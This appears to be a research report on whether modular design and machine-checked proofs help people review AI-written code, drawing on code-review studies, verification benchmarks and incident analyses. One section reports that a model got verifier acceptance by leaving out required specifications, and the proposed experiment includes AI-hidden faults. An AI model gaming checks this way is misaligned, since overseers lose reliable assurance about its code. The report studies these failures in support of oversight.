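Thompson wasn't surprised that the evolved circuit had no modules, since nothing in the method favoured them. Under other conditions, a search produces modules without anyone requiring them.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon demonstrated one such condition in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They evolved simulated circuits from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. One goal was to compute (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*z* XOR *w*), where XOR outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. When this goal stayed fixed, the search usually found circuits that worked but had no clear divisions. They then alternated between this goal and (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*z* XOR *w*), switching every 20 generations.

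Both goals need the same two XOR calculations and differ only in how they combine the results. An XOR takes four NAND gates, an AND takes two and an OR takes three, so a circuit with two separate XOR modules can keep those eight gates and change only the few at the end. Such circuits evolved under the switching goals and adapted to each switch within a few generations. The modules tended to disappear once the goal stopped changing. Switching between unrelated goals did not produce modules, which suggests that they help when new demands reuse parts of old ones. In 2007, Kashtan, Elad Noor and Alon found that switching between related goals could also speed up evolution, most of all on hard problems.

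Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that modularity can evolve under a constant goal if connections have a cost. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), they evolved small neural networks to detect whether a certain kind of pattern appeared in both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel input. Some runs rewarded only correct answers, while others also favoured networks with lower connection costs. After 25,000 generations, a standard index of modularity was typically 0.42 in the runs with a connection cost and 0.18 in those without. The network's main division separated the left half of the problem from the right in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it.

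The networks found with a connection cost also gave slightly more correct answers, even though the search without that cost could have found the same networks. The cost probably steered the search away from tangled networks that are hard to improve. This is an example of the exception to the subset argument, though on a problem that divides neatly in two.

These experiments suggest a milder alternative to a strict rule. A customer could penalize an AI system for every connection in its design, or keep changing the requirements in ways that reuse the same parts, and accept an integrated design if it still scored better than a modular one. The penalty would cover only the connections that somebody counts. In Thompson's circuit, it would have removed some wires, but the search could still have used the cells that affected the circuit without being wired to it.

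## Do human reviewers find more faults in modular work?

The main argument for requiring modules is that people can check them more easily, and a customer might accept some lost performance in return. Most of the evidence for this is indirect and concerns how much code people can read carefully, how well they understand it, and how the size of a change affects what they notice.

### How long a million lines takes to read

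Dr. Dobb's reports that in a study of code reviews at the networking company Cisco, engineers got the best results at about 300 lines of code an hour or less, and their effectiveness fell sharply after about an hour of reviewing. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives a higher limit of 500 lines an hour.

The change that Sumner accepted for Bun added 1,009,272 lines. Reading it once would take 3,364 hours at 300 lines an hour, or about 84 40-hour weeks, and 2,019 hours at 500 lines an hour. Few people could read carefully for 40 hours a week, though. A reviewer who read for four separate hours a day at the slower rate would get through 1,200 lines, so keeping up with the 11 days of writing would have taken about 76 such reviewers. At their fastest, the copies of Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, 260 times the Cisco reading speed of 300 lines an hour.

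These estimates are rough. Bun's new code was more familiar than most because it mirrored the old code, but checking it properly meant reading both programs.

People who read code slowly still miss many faults. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose programmers had reviewed their own work. Programmers who read at 200 lines an hour or slower found somewhat more than half of the faults in their code. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 5,000 hours to read Bun's change and could still miss nearly half of its faults.

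Dividing a program into modules does not by itself reduce the total time needed to read it. Bun now has about 780,000 lines of Rust in about 100 packages, so the average package has 7,800 lines and takes 26 hours to read at 300 lines an hour. A hundred people could read one package each, but they would still spend 2,600 hours in total. Modules save reading time later, when somebody changes one package and reviewers trust its interfaces enough to leave the other 99 unread.

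Bun's reviewers can save time when looking for memory faults, because Rust's compiler rejects many of them except in blocks that programmers mark as unsafe. Sumner counted about 27,000 lines of Bun's code in these blocks. A reviewer looking only for memory faults could start there and finish in 90 hours instead of 2,600. The review would actually take somewhat longer, because unsafe code often relies on the safe code around it to keep its assumptions true. The marking doesn't help reviewers find other faults, such as the crash on a stray byte.

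### Where the reading piles up

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the changes people merged contained 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier, and that each developer made 51% more changes a month. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about 2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1 times as many lines for someone to review. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

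Meta responded by sorting changes by risk. Its system, RADAR, estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident and has an AI reviewer examine it. The AI reviewer can approve a change only if it classifies every part as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. However, RADAR accepts changes because they look safe, so these figures don't show that it reviews as well as a person would. People still have to review the riskier changes, so modules would need to help with those.

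Reviews have slowed down at many other companies too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents, using firms that adopted later or not at all as a baseline. Their November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main estimates:

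| Measure | Change after adopting AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Changes submitted for review | +35.7% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Tasks completed | +13.7% (borderline significance) |

In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood describes the same pattern, in which developers with AI tools write much more code but don't release as much new software, because the later stages still depend on people.

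Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff infers that reviewers are catching the extra faults and sending them back to be fixed. That is plausible, but a reviewer's comment may not be about a fault, and users don't report every fault they find.

In the same data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff concludes that a company's capacity for review depends on how many people understand each part of its software. This suggests that modules would help, because a newcomer might learn one module and its contracts much faster than a whole integrated program. But the published estimates do not separate modular programs from integrated ones.

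*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of AI agents' merged changes on GitHub that nobody had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. However, for 40.1% of agents' changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had asked for the change. Agents' changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

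Reviewers don't always understand the changes they read. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

### Small changes and modular programs

Advice on code review usually recommends small changes, which is different from recommending modular programs, though people often treat the two as the same. The size of a change is how much code a reviewer receives at once, while modularity is how the parts of the finished program fit together. A 50-line change can touch ten modules, and a 2,000-line change can add a single module with a narrow interface.

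AgileConnection recommends changes of about 200 lines, and 400 at most, because reviewers in the Cisco data found fewer faults per line as changes grew. Part of that drop could occur because reviewers who spend the same time on every change find a similar number of faults in each, whatever its length. Dr. Dobb's gives a rate of 15 faults an hour. If a reviewer found 15 faults in an hour on each change, that would be 75 per thousand lines in a 200-line change but only 15 per thousand in a 1,000-line change. Large changes may also contain fewer faults per line, for instance if they mostly move old code around.

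Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known number of faults. Tobias Baum, Kurt Schneider and Alberto Bacchelli did this in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019). Their 50 participants, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small change and two larger ones, and found a significantly larger share of the faults in the small one.

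The researchers also tested each participant's working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. People with better working memory tended to find more of the faults that depended on code in several places, but working memory made almost no difference for other faults. This indirectly supports modular design, because a good division puts related code together and leaves the reader less to remember. However, a fault that depends on two modules is still spread across both, however clear each one is, which supports the critics.

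Two of the regressions in Bun show the difference between a fault visible in a few lines and one that depends on how several pieces of code interact. In the first, the new code set the size of a block of memory to 64 instead of 2,048, and a comment beside it marked 64 as a temporary stand-in. Anyone who read those lines carefully could have asked about it. The second made Bun print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr". Each piece of code involved looks reasonable alone. To find the fault by reading, a reviewer had to know that links in the terminal end with a backslash, that the code for colouring text treats a backslash specially, and that the Rust version inserted the link before it looked for colour markers, while the Zig version inserted it afterwards.

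Baum and colleagues' small change also gave people less to read in total. In *The Effects of Change Decomposition on Code Review* (2019), Marco di Biase, Magiel Bruntink, Arie van Deursen and Alberto Bacchelli tested division more directly. They had 28 developers, some professionals and some graduate students, review either one large change or the same work split into smaller, coherent changes. Those who reviewed the split version did not find more faults or understand the work's purpose better, but they reported fewer false problems and looked at more of the surrounding code. With only 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that splitting the same code is enough to help reviewers find more faults.

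Size can also distort comparisons of AI systems. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares changes from five coding agents. Changes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had more security warnings and heavier structure, and waited longer for a first review. They were also about eight times the median size of the other groups' changes, so the comparison can't show whether their structure caused the delay. Any comparison between modular and integrated programs would have the same problem unless it held length constant.

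### What experiments on program structure found

In *The Effect of Modularization and Comments on Program Comprehension* (1981), Scott Woodfield, Hubert Dunsmore and Vincent Shen gave 48 programmers a program to study and a 20-question quiz about it. They prepared eight versions, which were either undivided or divided into modules in one of three ways, each with and without comments. Comments helped, and the programmers understood the program best when each module hid one kind of data behind named functions, as Parnas's line storage does. A rule that required modules but didn't specify how to divide the program could therefore miss most of the benefit.

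Ted Tenny's *Program Readability: Procedures Versus Comments* (1988) is less favourable to modules. Students answered questions about one of six versions of a program, with or without comments and with or without procedures (named blocks of code that other code can call). The version with neither was the hardest to understand, and the version with comments but no procedures was the easiest. For a program short enough to read in one sitting, good comments can evidently help readers more than procedures do. That may not hold for a program of Bun's size, which one person could not read in full even with good comments.

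Reorganizing a program can also make it harder to follow at first. In *Old Habits Die Hard* (2015), Erik Ammerlaan, Wim Veninga and Andy Zaidman studied developers at a software company who worked with old code and a cleaned-up version of it. The developers understood the cleaned-up code better in some cases and worse in others, perhaps because they were used to the old style. Sumner had a similar concern about Bun and postponed most reorganization so that the team could still maintain the code.

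These three experiments measured understanding, which is part of oversight but not the same as finding faults. Counting the defects that reviewers report can also mislead. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior but made the code harder to understand or change. If modular code has fewer problems of that kind, its reviewers might report fewer defects in total while catching more of the faults that would cause a failure.

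### Short functions with different faults

AI-written code may also differ from the code in these experiments. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected human-written Python, Java and C functions from public projects. They had three AI coding assistants write each function again from its short description, producing 787,562 pairs. The AI-written functions had roughly half as many lines and branches (points where the program chooses between paths).

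Shorter functions take less time to read, but they weren't reliably safer. Automated tools reported more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI-written Python and Java than in the human-written versions. In C, the human-written code had more of the severe memory faults. Improta and colleagues found that standard measures of complexity provided little information about a function's faults once they took its length into account. A numerical score used to enforce modularity might therefore mostly measure length.

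The three assistants are older than today's best models. Improta and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks they chose as likely to produce problems. The tools reported defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. Nobody asked human reviewers to look for these faults, and the comparison covers single functions, not how functions combine into modules.

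### A record of which code does what

*AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) comes closer to testing a modularity requirement for AI systems. In the system it describes, also called AuditCoder, AI agents divide a task into subproblems before they write any code. Each subproblem has a permanent identifier and a contract. A graph records how the subproblems divide the task and which ones use the results of others.

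The agents then write the code for each subproblem. Every piece of code that the system registers, including code that joins other pieces, belongs to exactly one subproblem. Test results and later repairs carry that subproblem's identifier, so a reviewer can start from a line of code and find out what it was supposed to do, who or what checked it, and why it changed.

One of Huang and colleagues' examples is a program that handles seven-day passes. In an ordinary version, the code that tracks which days a pass covers is in separate places and shares a loop with another calculation. AuditCoder makes this tracking a separate subproblem. When the program wrongly drops day 1 from a pass that should cover days 1 to 7, an AI checker traces the fault to that subproblem. AuditCoder rewrites the subproblem's code, leaves the rest alone and reruns all the tests. It keeps the new code only if the results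 improve.

Huang and colleagues audited the records from 200 programming tasks. On average, 97.25% of the records for the lowest-level subproblems still had something in all four required fields: the code, the contract, the source of the inputs and the results of checks. This figure doesn't measure whether the contents are correct, so a record with a wrong contract would count as complete. An AI model checked the individual subproblems without running the code, so a record might also contain a mistaken approval.

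A separate test gives better evidence that the records point to the right place. Huang and colleagues planted one fault in each of 100 working programs. AuditCoder named a region to repair in 93 programs and named none in the other seven. People inspected the 93 regions and found the faulty subproblem in 88. A reviewer who looked only at the named region would have missed the fault in the remaining five.

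The regions may also contain a lot of code. Among the 200 original tasks, the system tried to repair the 44 programs that failed at first. The regions it chose covered 22% of the subproblems on average, but the repairs it kept changed about 56% of the finished program's lines. A reviewer who saw that a repair was limited to about a fifth of the subproblems might greatly underestimate how much code there was to read.

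The records did not help AI systems repair more faults either. AuditCoder fixed 85 of its 100 planted faults in one attempt, while two systems without such records fixed 86 and 87 in theirs. Its advantage would have to come from helping people, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how the records affect developers' review accuracy, effort or trust in the code. They also did not test AuditCoder on large programs with many connected files, where reviewers would need the most help. They warn that it may find no good boundaries when a program's correctness depends on a condition that involves many parts.

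### An experiment that would answer the question

None of the studies above varies how modular an AI-written program is and then counts the faults that people find in it. Most of the methods for such an experiment already exist. Researchers could ask an AI system to write three versions of the same program: an integrated one, one with a module for each step of the work, and one whose modules each hide a design decision behind a contract. All three should pass the same tests and be about the same length. Comparing the two modular versions would show whether reviewers benefit from any division into modules or only from one that hides design decisions.

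The researchers would then plant faults with the same visible effects in every version, as Huang and colleagues did when they compared AI systems. Half of the faults should lie within what would be a single module in the third version, and half should depend on two or more modules. Each reviewer would see one randomly chosen version, and all reviewers would have the same amount of time and the same AI assistant. Some would receive the whole program at once and others in small pieces, to separate the effect of structure from that of size. The researchers should count false alarms as well as faults found.

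Such an experiment would need many more people than most earlier ones had. Suppose reviewers find 50% of the faults in the integrated version and 60% in a modular one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

attempts to find a fault in each version. With ten faults per program, that means 39 reviewers for each version. The real number would be higher, because some people are much better at finding faults than others, so one person's ten attempts are not independent. Comparing the two kinds of fault separately would raise it again.

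The experiment should also include programs in which an AI system chose the module boundaries and deliberately hid a fault, because reviewers who are good at finding accidental faults may be bad at finding these. Researchers could leave out any fault that a machine-checked proof would rule out, since nobody needs to find those by reading.

A single overall score could hide the most useful result. This experiment has equal numbers of faults inside and between modules, so if reviewers of modular work found 20 percentage points more of the faults inside modules but 20 points fewer of those between them, the overall score would not change. In a real program, the same reviewers would find 16 points more of the faults overall if nine in ten lay inside modules, and 16 points fewer if nine in ten lay between them.

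## Do proofs of the parts add up to a proof of the whole?

A machine-checked proof can rule out a class of faults that reviewers would otherwise have to find by reading, but until recently proofs took far too much work for most software. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 23 lines of proof for every line of code. At the same rate, verifying Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust would take about 1,800 person-years.

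### How proof effort grows

That estimate assumes effort grows in proportion to a program's length. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), by Daniel Matichuk and colleagues, found faster growth. The study covered 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large verification projects. It measured the size of each lemma's statement by the number of definitions the statement depends on, and counted the lines needed to prove it, including the proofs of any other lemmas it uses. Proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long.

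When proofs grow like this, dividing a design into modules seems to reduce the total length of proof. Suppose that proving a statement that depends on *s* definitions takes *s*² lines. Proving a claim about a whole design then takes 10,000 lines if the claim depends on 100 definitions. If the design has five modules, and each module's contract depends on only 20 definitions, the five proofs take 5 × 20² = 2,000 lines. With *k* equal modules, the total is *k* × (*s*/*k*)² = *s*²/*k*.

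The contracts also have to describe what passes between the modules, and somebody has to prove that the contracts together imply the claim about the whole. If each contract needs five extra definitions and the joining argument depends on 30, the total is 5 × 25² + 30² = 4,025 lines, less than half the original. But if all five modules read and change the same data, each contract may depend on all 100 definitions. The five proofs would then take 50,000 lines, five times as many as the original.

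Matichuk and colleagues' data don't show that dividing a proof reduces the work this much in practice. The engineers had already divided their proofs into thousands of lemmas, and total proof length still grew with the square of the statement's size. Division alone is therefore not enough. Any reduction has to come from contracts that let each module be proved without considering most of the design, which requires narrow interfaces.

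### Contracts that are too weak for the caller

Several groups have tested whether AI systems can write contracts that fit together. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 300 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each program chains two to five functions, so one function's output becomes the next one's input. Every program had passed the verifier with its original contracts. Xu and colleagues removed those contracts and asked 13 models to write new ones.

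With up to eight attempts at each program, the models wrote valid Dafny about 95% of the time, but the verifier accepted only 7% even for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average in the paper's results table is about 1.3%, although the abstract gives 3.69%. On earlier benchmarks of single functions, models had passed the verifier more than 58% of the time.

Xu and colleagues examined 900 failures. In 39%, the contracts did not carry enough information from one function to the next. In 22%, the contracts or other annotations contradicted the code or each other, and one program asserted that 0 ≥ 1. In 14%, the reasoning failed on loops or recursion, where a proof must show that a condition holds at the start and remains true after every repetition. The rest included syntax errors and timeouts.

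In an example of the most common failure, a model wrote a contract for *digitSum*, a function that adds up the digits of a number, but didn't state that the result is never negative. The next function takes that result as input and requires it to be at least zero. Both functions work correctly, but the verifier relies on *digitSum*'s contract when it checks the call, so it can't rule out a negative number and rejects the program.

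In a Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, the caller has to establish P and can rely only on Q. An author can make C easier to prove by assuming more in P or guaranteeing less in Q, and either change makes the caller harder to prove. As with the incomplete contract for *sort*, a missing guarantee shows up only when another module needs it. *digitSum*, with its incomplete contract, would satisfy a modularity requirement that covered proofs of each module but not of how the modules fit together.

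The models in that study are now old. *CODEWALK* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on chains of Rust functions, using a verifier called Verus. In one chain, the first function takes the last character of each word in a list, and the second reports whether any of those characters is a Z. Given "az" and "by", the first returns "z" and "y", and the second returns true.

Fang and colleagues kept the code and a fixed statement of what each function must achieve. They also kept a driver, which is short code that calls the functions in order and asserts that each result meets its statement. The model had to supply the contracts and the conditions that hold throughout each loop. For the first function, it could write a contract that was true and easy to prove but guaranteed only that the result has one character per word. Verus would then reject the driver, because the contract doesn't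 specify which character the function takes from each word.

The table shows the percentage of programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed. The predicted figures assume that a model succeeds or fails on each function independently, so the prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol on three functions is 0.94³, or 83%.

| Functions in the chain | GPT-5.6 Sol | Predicted | Kimi K3 | Predicted |
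|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | – | 88% | – |
| 2 | 69% | 88% | 70% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 83% | 58% | 68% |
| 10 | 0% | 54% | 0% | 28% |

Both models did worse than predicted, as we would expect if joining the functions adds work. The size of the drop depends heavily on the model, since Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on single functions but much better on chains of three. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's rejected programs at two and three functions had used up their ten rounds of repair, so some might have passed with more rounds.

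Fang and colleagues found a similar decline in tasks without proofs. In one, a model had to work out how a program's running time grows with its input. GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 69% of single functions and 35% of ten-function chains. In a chain, the running time of one function can depend on the size of another's output. For example, a function that sorts *m* items typically takes time proportional to *m* log *m*, but if the function before it turns *n* items into *n*², the sorting takes time proportional to *n*² log *n*. A contract that gives only a function's running time is therefore too weak for working out the running time of a chain. It must also limit the size of the function's output.

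Another task was to decide whether two versions of a program always behave the same way. When one function in a chain of ten differed, GPT-5.6 Sol noticed 99% of the time, but when all ten matched, it correctly called the programs equivalent only 46% of the time. A single difference is enough to reject the chain, so accepting it depends on every part.

### Proofs that leave out the claim

Verus accepted 19 of GPT-5.6 Sol's ten-function programs, but Fang and colleagues counted none of them as solved. All 19 left out required specifications, so Verus had verified only a simplified fragment of the task. A verifier checks code against the conditions in the file it receives. If an AI system deletes the condition that a result must meet, the verifier has nothing to prove about that result and reports no error.

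Fang and colleagues caught these cases by restoring the original statements and driver before the final check, and by rejecting any file with required parts missing. They also banned commands that make Verus accept a claim without proof. Anyone who requires an AI system to deliver verified modules needs similar precautions. They should keep the specification where the system can't change it, then check that the accepted proof is about that specification.

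### Successes on much larger programs

Other projects have used contracts on programs thousands of times longer. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined a compiler, a machine-learning framework, an operating-system kernel and a database engine, all written by AI systems. Together, the four programs have 277,000 lines of code and 8,549 functions.

The FM-Agent system has a language model write each function's contract in ordinary language, based largely on what the function's callers need. For example, one function in the compiler recognizes the reserved words of the C language. To save time, it immediately rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 characters, which wrongly excludes "nullptr". A contract that a model derived from the function's own code repeated the mistake, but one derived from its caller required the function to recognize every reserved word, which exposed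 the fault.

The model then works through each function in small blocks. It infers what must be true after each block and compares the final result with the contract. If they don't match, the model writes up to ten tests to trigger a suspected fault in the complete program, and FM-Agent reports the fault only if a test succeeds. In about two days, FM-Agent found 522 new faults in the four systems. A simpler version, which derived contracts from the code and skipped the step-by-step reasoning, found 57 faults in the compiler, compared with 339 for the full system. Because that version made both changes at once, we can't tell how much each mattered.

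FM-Agent does not prove that the remaining code is correct. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee soundness, meaning that it may approve faulty code, and it doesn't handle programs whose parts run at the same time. Its results show that contracts help AI systems find faults in large programs, including some their developers had already tested.

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries are all part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each library has small test programs that pass it these inputs, and the proofs cover 239 of those programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's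 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The project automatically converted the tests into formal specifications, as the Russian technology site OpenNET explains in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then proved that the test programs don't crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs are about 180 million lines long and written in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of faults that earlier testing had missed.

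OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 processor instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so these proofs are probably much longer relative to the source code than seL4's. That length would have been a serious drawback when people wrote proofs by hand.

### Why the results differ so much

The studies set very different tasks:

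| Study | What the AI system had to show | Inputs covered | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The verifier accepts its contracts | All that the contracts allow | Up to 8 attempts | 7% for the best model |
| Fang and colleagues | Each function meets its fixed specification | All that the preconditions allow | 10 repair rounds, 80 minutes | 35% and 58% for three functions |
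| Ding and colleagues | A test triggers each suspected fault | Those in the tests | About 2 days, 3.4 billion tokens | 522 faults, no proof |
| Anthropic | The test program doesn't crash | Up to 64 megabytes | About 180 million lines of proof | 239 test programs |

Differences in the number of tokens (short pieces of text) used probably explain much of the gap. FM-Agent used about 400,000 tokens for each function. Fang and colleagues limited a model to 16,000 tokens in one call and 4,096 in each repair. At ten tokens a line, a proof of 600,000 lines would take about 6 million tokens, so no model could have written one under those limits. The low scores show what AI systems can prove within tight token limits, and they may be able to prove far more with higher ones.

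The property being proved also matters. "Does not crash" means the same thing for every program, so nobody had to write down what each of the 123 libraries is for. A library that decodes images could return the wrong picture every time and still satisfy its specification, whereas the functions in Fang and colleagues' chains had to return the right answers. AI systems can prove more than the absence of crashes, however. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published standard for its format.

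The 64-megabyte limit still leaves far more possible inputs than anyone could test, but it excludes some that could cause failures. Many programs store lengths as 32-bit numbers, which can't exceed about 2.1 billion if they also allow negative values. A program could be proved correct for every input within the limit and still crash on a 3-gigabyte file because the file's length doesn't fit.

Finally, 239 is a count of successes, so it is not directly comparable to the success rates that Xu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues report on fixed sets of tasks.

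These proofs show that AI systems can complete a long proof covering all the functions of a real program. Each theorem is about a complete test program, so any contracts Claude used between functions do not appear in the final statement, like the middle specifications in Chlipala's layered proofs. But the theorems do not add up to a proof about an application that uses two of the libraries. A test program calls its library in one particular way, while an application might call the same functions in a different order or pass in memory that it has already released. Covering the application would require a contract that states which calls are safe and a proof that the application makes only those calls.

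### Whole programs against summaries

Neither *FM-Agent* nor the library project compared the same proof with and without modules. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) made a comparison of this kind, but with a language model's judgement instead of proof. Li and Song asked models to find memory faults, such as reading past the end of a block, in programs from an international verification competition. In one condition, the model received the whole program at once. In the other, a system called NLForge started with the functions that call no others. The model summarized what each function does to memory and what its callers must ensure, then checked the callers using these summaries instead of the code of the functions they call.

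On a set of short artificial programs, working from summaries reduced false alarms from 153 to 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 307 to 183 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, it raised them from 63 to 137. Adding the other two sets of programs changes the picture:

| Model | Missed faults, whole program | Missed faults, summaries | False alarms, whole program | False alarms, summaries |
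|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 6 | 267 | 307 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 218 | 97 | 106 | 277 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65 | 113 | 490 | 364 |

Across the three models, summaries led to 85 fewer missed faults and 85 more false alarms, so the total number of wrong answers stayed at 1,164. No model improved on both measures. The tradeoff may still be worthwhile for a safety check, and the competition's scoring penalizes a missed fault twice as heavily as a false alarm.

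Summaries helped most on the set that contains complicated real programs, where missed faults fell from 84 to 32 and false alarms from 12 to 10. They did worst on programs that build linked lists and similar structures, where false alarms rose from 328 to 522. Whether such a program is safe depends on the pointers among many blocks of memory, which are hard to describe in a short summary. If the summary omits a fact the caller needs, a safe call can look unsafe, just as the verifier rejected a correct program because of *digitSum*'s contract. Li and Song also warn that a mistake in one summary can spread to every function that relies on it.

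CPAchecker, an established verifier that uses formal logic, made no wrong decisions on a slightly larger selection of the programs but left 247 of 2,786 undecided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with NLForge decided every case, missing 4 faults and raising 354 false alarms. A customer who wants a guarantee could accept CPAchecker's decisions and use a language model's warnings to choose which of the undecided programs to examine first.

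### What a person must still read

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. In the library project, people can ignore the 180 million lines of proof, but they need to read the test programs, the definition of a crash, and the model of the processor and operating system. OpenNET notes that the proofs don't cover problems caused by concurrent threads, code loaded at runtime, or faulty hardware.

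Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model. The cryptography company Succinct ran into this difficulty when it used Claude to verify the mathematics of its system VEIL. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a mistake in the part that people had to trust made one theorem weaker than the claim in the company's paper. The work also uncovered a real bug. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool to help people audit the formal statements, and recommends building one early.

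Some specifications are too long for anyone to check reliably by reading. In the project with Theorem, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. To check whether the interpreter matched real Python, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, so people could concentrate on the remaining 850 or so, which turned out to be known edge cases. However, this test can't reveal a mistake in a feature that none of the programs uses.

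People who want to reuse or replace the parts of a modular design have more to read, because a module's contract is the whole specification for anyone who obtains the module separately. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a C function that adds an item to the end of a list. It has 16 lines of code and 34 lines of supporting specifications, most of which a reader can leave to the verifier. Its two-line contract requires only that the function receive a list that doesn't loop back on itself and return another such list, so a function that returned the original list without adding the item would also satisfy it.

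## How often do systems fail where their parts meet?

Researchers have counted failures between modules in spacecraft, cloud services, formally verified programs and software written by AI agents. Their figures range from about 0.1% to 97%, largely because they chose their cases differently.

### Spacecraft and cloud services

Robyn Lutz's 1993 paper examined software errors in two NASA projects that explored the outer planets, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo (summarized in the 2017 blog post *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*). Engineers found the errors during integration and system testing, and all had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, then to the weakness in the development process that allowed the mistake. The most common sources were written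 requirements that didn't match what the spacecraft needed and misunderstandings of how the software connected to the rest of the system.

This sample leaves out errors that programmers had already removed while testing single modules. Integration tests run modules together, so they are especially likely to expose mismatches between them. The results may therefore partly reflect the stage of testing at which the engineers looked for errors.

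Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, studied failures between cloud systems that were each working as specified. They read 55 public incident reports: 20 recent ones each from Google and Microsoft, and all 15 that Amazon had published with detailed summaries. They attributed 11 of the incidents, or 20%, to such failures. In one, a monitor that Google had deregistered reported zero resource use for the company's user-ID system. A separate quota system treated zero as the expected load and cut the user-ID system's allowance, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail.

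Public incident reports rarely explain the code, so Tang and colleagues also examined seven open-source systems. They searched for reports of serious, resolved problems that named at least two of the systems in the title or summary, and took a random sample of 360. Two team members labelled each report independently, and a senior member helped settle disagreements. They classified 120 as failures between systems that each worked as designed. In another 26, one system had failed by itself and the other couldn't handle the failure. The remaining 214 did not involve a failure across systems. The 120 make up 33% of the sample, but this is not a share of all failures because every sampled report named at least two systems.

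One of the 120 failures involved Spark, which analyses large data sets, and HDFS, which stores them. HDFS reported the size of compressed files as −1, and Spark rejected any file with a negative size, so jobs that read compressed files failed. The developers changed Spark to accept −1, but other programs that read from HDFS could still fail in the same way. Developers fixed 115 of the failures in code, 46 of them by adding checks or error handling like this, without repairing the interaction itself.

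Complicated interfaces caused more failures than simple ones. Of the 61 failures in exchanging data, 35 involved tables and none involved simple key-value pairs. This supports the advice to keep interfaces narrow, although Tang and colleagues did not measure how often the systems exchanged each kind of data.

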